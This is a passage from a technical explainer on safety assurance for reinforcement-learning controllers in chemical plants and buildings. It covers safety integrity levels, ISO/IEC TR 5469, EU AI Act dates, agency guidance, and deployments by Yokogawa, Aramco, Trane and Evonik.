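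With that factor, the reactor's fallback policy would cancel out the extra runaways in the table, and the trip would need only SIL 1 again. But whether the fallback counts as independent depends on what went wrong. A fallback that uses the same thermometer and valve as the learned policy can still correct a bad valve setting, but it fails too if the thermometer sticks or the coolant valve jams, so it gets no credit in those cases. To get credit in all three cases, the fallback needs its own thermometer and a second valve.

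A filter that relies on the learned dynamics model has a weaker claim to credit, because it shares the policy's model errors.

IEC 61511 also limits how many items in one accident scenario may involve the ordinary control system. According to Kenexis, the committee considered a limit of one too restrictive and settled on two. In the reactor, the learned policy's failure is one item and the fallback is another. An operator alarm on the same control system would be a third, so engineers could not count it. A second copy of the controller on standby doesn't change this, as Marszal also stresses.

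A factor of 10 is small enough to test directly. If the fallback failed one time in ten, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing 29 independent trials in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and one in 1,000 takes almost 3,000, so engineers instead calculate the reliability of a trip from the failure rates of its parts, the design of the system and the time between tests.

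That calculation suits valves and relays, which wear out or break at random. Software fails *systematically*, meaning that the same fault produces the same error whenever the same conditions return. IEC 61508 therefore requires particular development methods for software, and stricter ones at higher levels. These methods work from a specification of what the program should do, which nobody writes for each weight of a neural network.

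### AI inside a safety function

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI, and that some forbid it. It offers a scheme for deciding what can be done in each case, but as a technical report it sets no binding requirements. India adopted its text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

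The scheme sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet the existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, such as further testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III.

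The scheme also considers how close the AI is to the safety function. The examples from the reactor are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | makes automatic decisions in the safety system | a network decides when to trip the plant |
| A2 | works in the safety system without making its decisions | a network checks the trip's thermometer for drift |
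| B1, B2 | helps engineers develop the safety system | a program searches for errors in the trip logic |
| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | the learned policy changes how often the trip must act |
| D | is outside and cannot affect it | a network forecasts sales on a separate computer |

The learned policy belongs to level C, for which TR 5469 gives almost the same example, an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. Level C is much easier to justify than level A1, but it still has requirements. In TR 5469's example scheme, only AI at level D may keep learning in operation. AI at levels A to C may learn only during development, so a policy that retrains itself every night on the plant's new data would not fit level C.

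According to TR 5469, a system architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to only improving the AI. The report describes conventional backup controllers, supervisors that limit the AI's output, and barrier functions like those discussed earlier. It also warns that a simple limit can restrict the AI so much that the system behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI.

TR 5469's planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have more authority because it will be a *technical specification*, which can contain requirements. The requirements will be in Part 1, and ISO/IEC's listing for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* gives May 2024 as the project's start date. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same three topics as TR 5469: AI within safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI as a development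 tool. Voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April 2026. National standards bodies comment on such drafts, and the text can still change considerably before publication.

### Can an uncertainty estimate count as safety evidence?

Much of the research on safe model-based reinforcement learning relies on uncertainty estimates, so it matters whether an assessor would accept them. TR 5469 mentions limits on estimated uncertainty as a possible acceptance criterion. It also describes wrappers that rate the quality of each decision, so that a program or a person can judge whether to trust it.

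Calibrated methods strengthen the case. The 94% guarantee calculated earlier for Sinha and colleagues' alarm leaves a 6% chance of failure, which is numerically within the range for SIL 1.

The report also contains the main objections. Uncertainty measures can be overconfident, and classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. This happens with inputs far from the training data, but tiny changes to a familiar input can also cause it. Engineers can calculate a confidence interval for the largest error but not a hard upper bound, and the interval assumes that the test data resemble the data in operation. That assumption fails for the reactor at 115 °C, where all five networks agree on a wrong prediction.

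Another objection is that engineers assign credit for one hazard at a time, while a calibrated error rate is usually an average over many. An alarm that misses 6% of dangerous events may catch every burst of hot feed and miss every case of a fouled jacket. The networks would make the same mistake every time, whereas a relay that fails at random 6% of the time might work on the next occasion.

An uncertainty estimate is weak evidence by itself, but its measured performance as an alarm for one named hazard could be good evidence. If the alarm sounded in time in all of 29 independent, realistic tests with bursts of hot feed, it would have about the same support as any other layer credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10. Those tests would not show whether the alarm works for fouling. For hazards that nobody can reproduce, it is sensible to install the alarm but claim no credit for it. TR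 5469 places AI that adds protection without being essential to it in level C, along with the learned policy.

### A safety case for the reactor

A *safety case*, which TR 5469 calls an assurance case, is a document that uses an explicit argument to connect a safety claim to its evidence. Its value lies mostly in the argument, because test results alone don't show why those tests are enough, and a reader can't easily see what is missing.

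The reactor's main claim could be that the vessel will burst at most once in 100,000 years with the learned policy in control. The argument is that four things would all have to go wrong, and that their combined frequency is low enough:

$$1 \text{ per year} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5} \text{ per year}.$$

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy starts at most one runaway a year | searches in the digital twin, then three years of staged operation without a runaway | retraining, or a new feedstock |
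| The fallback stops nine runaways in ten | 29 successful physical tests in a row | tests that all used a clean jacket |
| The relief valve fails at most one time in 100 | sizing calculations and inspections | a reaction that releases more gas than expected |
| The trip fails at most one time in 100 | failure data for its parts, and regular tests | a bypass that someone forgot to remove |

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, so the safety case needs a fifth claim that they do. The fallback and the trip would both fail by coincidence in one runaway in every 1,000 ($0.1 \times 0.01$). If a power failure disables both in another runaway in every 1,000, the risk of both failing doubles, although each layer still meets its own target.

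The claim about the learned policy needs its own argument. AMLAS, a published method from the University of York for assuring machine-learned components, builds this argument in six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. For the reactor, the work on data would show early on that the records contain no readings above 100 °C. The company could then restrict the policy to the temperatures the records cover before months of training.

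TR 5469 approaches the same problem by listing the properties that the data, the training and the output should each have, and choosing methods and acceptance criteria for each property. The criteria must fit the company's general limit on risk. In this case, a criterion such as DEPLOY-RL's failure rate of 5% per run would be acceptable only if few of those failures were runaways.

### When the EU AI Act applies

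Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. An industrial controller can be high-risk because of the infrastructure it serves or the product it is part of. In both cases, this usually depends on whether it is a *safety component*. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined this as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

For infrastructure, Annex III of the Act covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. On that reading, a learned alarm that protects an electricity network is more clearly a safety component than a learned policy that schedules the network's generators.

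A chemical reactor isn't on the Act's infrastructure list, but it could still fall under the Act as a product, since the 2024 text listed pressure equipment. That would apply only if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Whether the learned policy is a safety component seems debatable. Its failure alone would cause a shutdown, not an explosion, but a lawyer could argue that anything able to start a runaway reaction endangers people.

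The *Digital Omnibus*, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the dates for both groups.

| The AI is a safety component of | Duties apply from | Through |
|---|---|---|
| critical infrastructure (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | the AI Act |
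| a product in Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 | the AI Act |
| machinery (now in Annex I, Section B) | 2 August 2028 | mainly the Machinery Regulation |

Under the original AI Act, as the law firm Cooley explains, an AI safety component in a machine could have had to comply with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where only a few provisions of the Act apply directly. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the European Commission must now write the AI requirements into machinery law, in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Until it does, manufacturers of industrial robots will not have the full text of their obligations. The Machinery Regulation as adopted in 2023 already required an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and keep changing their behaviour.

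The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have standards and guidelines before the duties began, because these turn general legal terms into concrete procedures. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Timeline Shifts* reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Such guidelines may settle cases like the reactor's.

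The business federation FEDIL lists the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and a conformity assessment. If the reactor's controller were high-risk, four of these duties would directly affect its design.

| Duty | What it could mean for the reactor |
|---|---|
| Risk management | repeat the hazard analysis when the policy, the feedstock or the jacket changes |
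| Accuracy | report forecast errors for hot states separately, not only the average |
| Logging | record each proposed action, each correction by the filter and each switch to the fallback, with the readings at the time |
| Human oversight | let operators stop the policy at any moment and see why the fallback has taken over |

These duties apply in addition to the integrity levels, so a company could document its learned policy perfectly under the AI Act and still have a trip that fails ten times too often. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, which ended under the 2024 text if the design changed significantly. A company that often retrains its policy should find out in advance which updates would count as a significant change.

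### Advice from cyber-security agencies

The most specific official advice on AI in plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cyber-security agency CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The document states that following it is voluntary.

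Some of the agencies' advice supports the design developed for the reactor. They advise operators to first ask whether established technology would do the job, to set thresholds at which a plant returns to a system without AI, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. The AI should pass tests on separate equipment before it reaches the production system. The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant's network instead of giving an outside AI system permanent access to it. That suits a model trained on a remote computer, but a policy that sets a valve has to send commands back in, so it should run inside the plant.

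The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. They are also cautious about other kinds of AI, such as a small network trained on the reactor's temperatures. They advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before the operators notice them.

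The reactor would need a valve setting every minute, too often for a person to approve each one. More practically, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to determine when a human has to step in. For example, the policy could act alone between 93 and 98 °C and need an operator's approval to leave that range. Full cooling would remain automatic, since an operator who needs six minutes to respond would be too late.

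Operators also need to know how far to trust the system's alarms. The agencies ask companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. For the detector described earlier, that ratio would be about 105 to one. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to run a plant without it, and they recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as readings from a vibration sensor or a second temperature sensor.

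Human intervention can be dangerous. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems too slow, unaware that it has slowed down for black ice. Similarly, a reactor operator might close the valve at 106 °C because the vessel looks normal and full cooling reduces yield. The screen should show the 112 °C limit, and the controls should prevent the operator from closing the valve until the temperature has come down.

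## What has happened when learned controllers ran real plants?

Learned controllers have run a distillation column, a gas-treatment unit and the cooling of large buildings, some for months. The companies involved report lower energy use, and none reports an accident. In most cases the controller could change only a few settings, and the equipment that already protected the plant stayed in place. Of the controllers with a detailed public account, only one checked its own uncertainty before acting. These deployments are therefore fairly good evidence for limiting a controller's authority and keeping conventional protection, but weak evidence for relying on learned uncertainty estimates. The Siemens studies described earlier tested their policies in simulation, so they add no evidence from real plants.

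### Two valves on a distillation column

The best-known case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, and the column should use waste heat instead of steam as far as possible. A sudden change in the weather disrupts both. Operators set two key valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle them, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account by Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's control system.

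From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a learned policy set both valves instead. It came from Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. According to Yokogawa (2022), the two companies spent about a year and a half preparing the trial. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it with FKDPP. They then checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. During this stage, operators entered the proposed valve settings by hand, and experienced operators judged whether the settings made sense. The policy controlled the valves directly only after these checks.

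The plant kept its emergency shutdown, fire protection and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. The companies also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Over 35 days (840 hours), all the product met the standard for shipping, and the operators essentially only had to watch.

The operators did not find this easy at first. A member of the plant's team told Yokogawa that several of them called his mobile phone during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators were in effect a novelty detector, and on this occasion their alarms were false. But an unfamiliar action at the reactor could just as well be the start of a runaway, and a nervous operator would then be right to stop the policy.

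By the rule of three, 840 hours without a failure support a failure rate below one in 280 hours, or about one in 12 days. That bound was low enough to justify a longer trial.

### What FKDPP does and does not learn

*AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, describes FKDPP as finding control strategies "without predefined models". That phrase can mislead, because although FKDPP is model-free in the sense that it does not learn a dynamics model from data, it practises in a simulator that somebody has to build first. At Yokkaichi, the knowledge of how the column responds came from engineers and design documents.

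For a plant with narrow records, this can be an advantage. If a simulator contains the reactor's heat balance, the policy can be trained on conditions at 115 °C even though the records stop at 100 °C. However, any error in the simulator would affect the policy, and Yokogawa's description of the method includes nothing that would warn of it during operation. Yokogawa defines its "autonomous control AI" as robust enough to handle, to a certain extent, situations that it has not met before. This is a claim about how well the policy generalises, but Yokogawa's announcements describe no estimate of when it will fail to do so. The papers Yokogawa cites on the algorithm concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant.

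### From trial to routine use

The policy resumed control of the column after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted it after almost a year of testing. The column had run stably in summer and winter, despite a difference of about 40 °C in outside temperature, and the company observed no problems. Steam consumption and the related CO₂ emissions fell by 40%.

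According to a footnote in the announcement, the 40% cut is relative to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. That may not be all the steam the column uses, so installing FKDPP may lower the total steam bill by less than 40%. If maintaining the level took a quarter of the column's steam, for example, a 40% cut would save 10% of the total.

The announcement also lists robustness as a benefit, because the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. According to Yokogawa's later account, a new and more stable version started operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both statements can be true, since the earlier model may have been usable but replaced by a better one. The replacement affects how many operating hours count as evidence for the new version. If that version ran from the start of April 2022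 until the announcement at the end of March 2023, it had run for at most about 8,700 hours, and the first 840 hours of operation belong to a different policy. With no failures, 8,700 hours support a failure rate below one in 2,900 hours, while HSE's limit for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours.

One of the plant's staff puts the reliability of the current model at 100%. A better reason for confidence, from the same interview, is that the plant has safety instrumentation and the operators can stop the AI and return to normal operation. Before the AI, operators set these two valves by hand, so the fallback policy at Yokkaichi is at least partly a person. It will work only as long as the operators can still do the job, and they will need practice after several years of watching the AI do it.

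The policy keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level. The plant's operators plan to use a new model to reach 2%, and to return to the present one if the new one does not perform well enough. Keeping the old version ready is a simple precaution that would suit any plant that retrains its policy.

### Several agents at a gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced a much larger application at the Fadhili gas plant. The plant's acid gas removal unit uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, then heats the solution with steam so it can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves acid gas in the product, while too much wastes energy.

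According to Yokogawa (2025), several coordinated FKDPP agents now control the unit directly. The company again trained and tested them on a simulator, then introduced them section by section in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to use the safety functions already there. Engineer Live adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behaviour near operating limits, and that the interlocks remained intact.

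Yokogawa reported initial results of 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower power use, a steadier process and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't include the measurement period or the baseline for these percentages, so for now they show little more than that the agents work well enough for Aramco to keep them.

Suppose two separate agents, rather than a single policy, control the amine and steam valves, and each has adapted during training to the other's usual behaviour. If a fault returns the amine valve to manual control, the steam agent has to operate under conditions that its training may not have included. Tests of a fallback should therefore include switching off one agent at a time.

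Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the technology would become part of a standard product. From 19 November 2026, version R7.02 of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, would include AI functions for control and estimation as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) gives more detail, but software wrote this French article and nobody reviewed it before publication, so its details need checking. It describes the control function as a block inside the field control station, the computer that also runs the PID loops, and says operators can follow the block on their usual screens. It says the estimation function runs on a separate station and calculates quantities such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows.

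If that description is right, installation becomes much easier, but the learned policy and the PID loops that might replace it would share a computer, so a hardware fault could disable both. That need not be dangerous if the trip is separate, but an engineer could not count the loops as independent protection against such a fault. The product launch adds no evidence about performance, because every plant needs its own simulator and policy. For the same reason, results from a column in Japan are little evidence of how a learned controller would perform on another customer's reactor.

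### An uncertainty check on building chillers

The most informative trial tested learned control of the chillers that supply cold water to air conditioning in buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building equipment, carried out at a university campus and at a site with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

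Every five minutes, the program chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines should run. An ensemble of neural networks predicted 25 quantities from the current readings and a proposed action. One was the average power over a fixed period ahead. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that certain sensors would reach in that period. The program tried about 100,000 possible actions and kept only those that satisfied

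$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

for every limited quantity. Here $\mu_c$ is the ensemble's average prediction, $\sigma_c$ the spread of its networks, $u$ the limit and $\alpha$ a chosen weight.

Suppose the supply water must stay below 7.5 °C, and five networks predict highest temperatures of 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6 and 7.8 °C for some action. The average, 7.4 °C, is within the limit. But the standard deviation is 0.28 °C, so with $\alpha = 1$ the cautious estimate is 7.68 °C and the program discards the action.

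Among the remaining actions, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus $\alpha$ times the spread. Occasionally it explored, and then it favoured actions with a larger spread because trying them produces useful data. Whether or not it was exploring, it used uncertainty about a limit only to rule actions out. Treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently is sensible where the worst likely outcome of an experiment is an hour of wasted energy.

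These networks directly predict the highest temperature of the coming period. They are not dynamics models, because they do not predict the next state, and so they avoid the errors that build up over a rollout. But the prediction holds only if later actions resemble those in the records, and it cannot reach values that never occur there. A network trained this way on the reactor's archive would have no example of a highest temperature above 100 °C.

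The margin also leaves out ordinary fluctuation. Each network learns only an average, so the spread between networks reflects only epistemic uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, the margin shrinks towards zero, and an action whose average prediction is exactly at the limit may then break it about half the time.

### Networks that ignored the action

The records from before the trial covered less than a year of operation under the existing controller, which followed fixed, deterministic rules. Many settings never changed. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on such records often predicted from the state alone, without using the action. Their average error was still small because the action hardly varied in the records.

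The problem that earlier sections described for the invented reactor appeared here in a real plant. Disagreement among the ensemble's networks might not reveal it. If all the networks ignore a setting, they will predict the same outcome for every value of it, and the prediction for an untried value will look as certain as the prediction for the usual one.

Luo and colleagues detected the fault with tests based on what engineers know about chillers. In one test, they changed a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. They also gave different groups of predictions their own inputs and parts of the network, which brought the predictions closer to expectations. An engineer could test the reactor's networks in the same way. Under the earlier cooling rule, closing the valve by ten percentage points should add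 0.6 °C per minute, and a network that predicts no change should not be used to control the valve.

The most informative data came from running the learned controller, because it varied its actions. But it produced only about 300 examples a day, and the facility managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks.

### What the building trials measured

Luo and colleagues used a much better comparison than those in the chemical plant trials. The learned and existing controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the existing controller beforehand, which made the comparison fairer.

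The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the machines ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer choices. For the same reason, a controller will probably save less when the reactor runs near its limits.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could guarantee only the action limits, because a program can check a proposed setting before sending it. Meeting the sensor limits depended on predictions, and the facility tolerated small violations. In the trial for which Luo and colleagues show the violations, the learned controller stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. At other times, the action limits contradicted one another and left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out with the facility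 managers which limits were needed.

The building management system also ran its own safety checks. It could change an action before passing it on, or switch back to the old rules.

The program retrained its networks every day on all the data so far. Strictly speaking, each version therefore ran for at most 24 hours, which even without a failure only supports a failure rate below one per eight hours, by the rule of three. That bound is good enough for an office, where a failure makes the room slightly too warm, but daily retraining would be indefensible at the reactor.

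### Policies from learned dynamics models

Data centres have also tried model-based controllers. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) summarises a method that matches work Google published in 2018. A program explored randomly but cautiously to learn a linear model of how fan speeds and water flow affect temperatures on the server floor. It then used the model for MPC, which replans constantly and so limits the effect of model errors and disturbances. According to the summary, this cooled a large commercial system safely and cheaply. A linear model is quick to learn and easy to inspect, but it would be a poor choice for the reactor, whose response changes qualitatively at 112 °C.

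*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes a controller trained offline, because its designers worried that learning by trial and error would take too long and could overheat the servers. They collected data from a test facility cooled by outside air and fitted models of the supply air's temperature and humidity, two of them neural networks. They calculated the power of the cooling coils from thermodynamics. The policy was trained entirely in these models before it controlled the real facility. Combining learned and physical models in this way is similar to what was advised for the reactor.

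Coal-fired power stations are perhaps the closest industrial match. Zhan, Xu and colleagues describe DeepThermal, a system that learns a simulator of a boiler's combustion from operating records, then trains a policy on both those records and simulated data. It first filters the simulated data so that the policy does not train on predictions that are likely to be unreliable. They report that they installed the system at four large plants in China and that it improved combustion efficiency. Like the penalties in MOPO and MOReL, this filtering happens during training, so it does not check an action just before the plant carries it out.

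*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that, across data centres, evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. Researchers often report how accurately a model forecasts without measuring how much energy the forecast saved. The review also reports a result relevant to safety filters. A method that first imitated existing behaviour and then corrected unsafe actions led to far fewer temperature violations than one that only changed the reward. This is consistent with the earlier argument that training alone cannot keep a policy within its limits.

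### Recommendations that operators can refuse

In Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, the chemical company Evonik uses a system called COMPAS to recommend operating conditions for processes such as distilling 1-butene from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and decide whether to follow them. Evonik says historical data cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in, so its engineers started with physical simulations and checked them against real operating data. They then ran more than a million simulated scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results, which cut the calculation time from hours to seconds.

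COMPAS has a learned model but no learned policy that acts on the plant. It is a useful comparison because it shows how much a company can gain without giving a program control. Evonik reports a fall of about 6% in specific steam consumption, meaning steam per unit of product, and of more than 8.8% in CO₂ emissions. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, refers to an October 2026 paper in which Evonik researchers found an average reduction of 6% in *daily* steam consumption after the dashboard's introduction in late 2024. The two measures differ if output changes, since a plant that makes 6% less product may use 6% less steam a day without becoming more efficient.

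Some of the saving comes from running closer to the limit. Operators had traditionally kept a safety margin to ensure product quality, and they can use the models to work out how much of it to give up. A wrong recommendation may put the product out of specification, but that risk is tolerable. The reactor's margin below 112 °C protects safety as well as quality, so an advisory system that steadily reduced it would be dangerous even if an operator approved each step.

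Evonik is now developing an automatic transfer of the results to the control system. Before Evonik removes the operators' review, it would help to know how often they rejected a recommendation, and why. If they rejected, say, one in 50 and were usually right, their review has helped keep the plant safe, and the automatic version would need another safeguard in its place.

Honeywell's assistant for control rooms comes closer to predicting critical states. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), Chevron and TotalEnergies tried it before its release, and its predictions came an average of five to ten minutes before an alarm would normally have sounded. The operator in the reactor example needs six minutes, so a ten-minute warning would leave enough time to prevent the alarm, but a five-minute warning would not. The average is also hard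 to judge without knowing how many warnings were false and how many alarms the assistant failed to predict.

### Where the safety came from

| | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant | Building chillers | Evonik's 1-butene column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | FKDPP | several FKDPP agents | ensemble and search over actions | models that reproduce simulations |
| Learned dynamics model | no | no | no, predicts averages and extremes | no, predicts results of operating conditions |
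| Training data | simulator | simulator | the plant's own records | over a million simulations |
| Authority | two valves | acid gas removal unit | 12 settings | none, operators decide |
| Uncertainty check | none described | none described | margin from the ensemble's spread | none described |
| Other safeguards | interlocks, emergency shutdown, return to normal operation | existing safety functions | fixed limits, building system's checks | operators' review |
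| Duration | 35 days, then about a year, then routine use | not given | three months per site | since late 2024 |
| Reported result | 40% less steam for the liquid level | 10–15% less amine and steam, 5% less power | 9% and 13% less energy | 6% less steam |
| Compared with | earlier manual control | not given | old controller on alternate days | period before the dashboard |
| Reported by | Yokogawa and the plant's owner | Yokogawa | Luo and colleagues | Evonik |

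The published accounts of Yokkaichi and Fadhili attribute safety to simulator testing and each plant's existing protection. This is plausible because a policy that controls only two valves can do limited harm before an interlock or an operator intervenes, and the companies chose tasks in which most mistakes would waste steam or reduce product quality.

The building chillers are the only case in the table where a learned uncertainty estimate could have prevented violations. The trial cannot show whether it did, because the margin ran alongside the fixed limits and the building system's own checks. Luo and colleagues did not test the controller with individual parts switched off because conditions changed too much for a fair comparison in the time they had.

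Such a test would be long but possible. The controller could alternate between days with the margin and days without it ($\alpha = 0$ in the check on limits). Suppose a limit is broken on 10% of the days without the margin, and the margin halves that. The test would then need about 430 days of each kind, almost two and a half years in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The three-month trials gave each controller about 45 days per site. Ten similar buildings could complete the test in one season, and buildings are better suited to it than chemical plants because a violation there usually means a warm room.

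### What the savings figures leave out

Only the building trials compared the learned controller with another one over the same period. A comparison with an earlier period also includes the effects of anything else that changed. The feed may have been purer, the winter milder or the heat exchangers cleaner after a shutdown, and operators tend to take more care of a unit while visitors are measuring it. The weather alone could produce a saving of 5% or 6%, but is unlikely to produce one of 40%.

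The alternating design is less practical in plants where the effects of control last longer. In a building, these effects mostly fade within hours, so dropping two hours of data after each switch is enough. In a distillation network with large tanks, one controller's product may still be in the system days later, so each controller would have to run for weeks at a time. The trial would need to be longer, but it should still include a comparison.

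Companies that built, sold or used the systems reported all the savings in the table. The figures may still be accurate, and the chiller paper openly describes its difficulties, but the companies' involvement affects which results reach the public. Nobody knows how many industrial trials ended without a public report. Suppose ten plants try a learned controller, each has a 20% chance of a serious failure, and only the successful ones issue a press release. On average, readers will see eight announcements and no failures, so a 20% failure rate will look like zero.

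Even complete reports of these trials would contain few dangerous moments. A 35-day trial lasts about 50,000 minutes, so at the rate assumed earlier for the reactor, one critical minute in 100,000, it should contain about half a critical minute. A good record over that period shows that the policy handles ordinary weather and feed. The tokamak experiment, by contrast, ran close to the machine's limit and exposed a heating restriction that training had left out, a kind of fault that steady operation rarely reveals.

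It would be more useful for companies to publish how often the existing protection had to act before and after the learned controller took over, which they could do without waiting for an accident. Yokogawa's announcements don't include these counts. If a trip used to act three times a year on average, the chance of it not acting at all in the first year with the new controller would be about 5% even if the controller made no difference. A year without trips would therefore be modest evidence that the controller reduces the demand on the trip. An increase from three to ten would be a clear warning, even if the steam bill went down.
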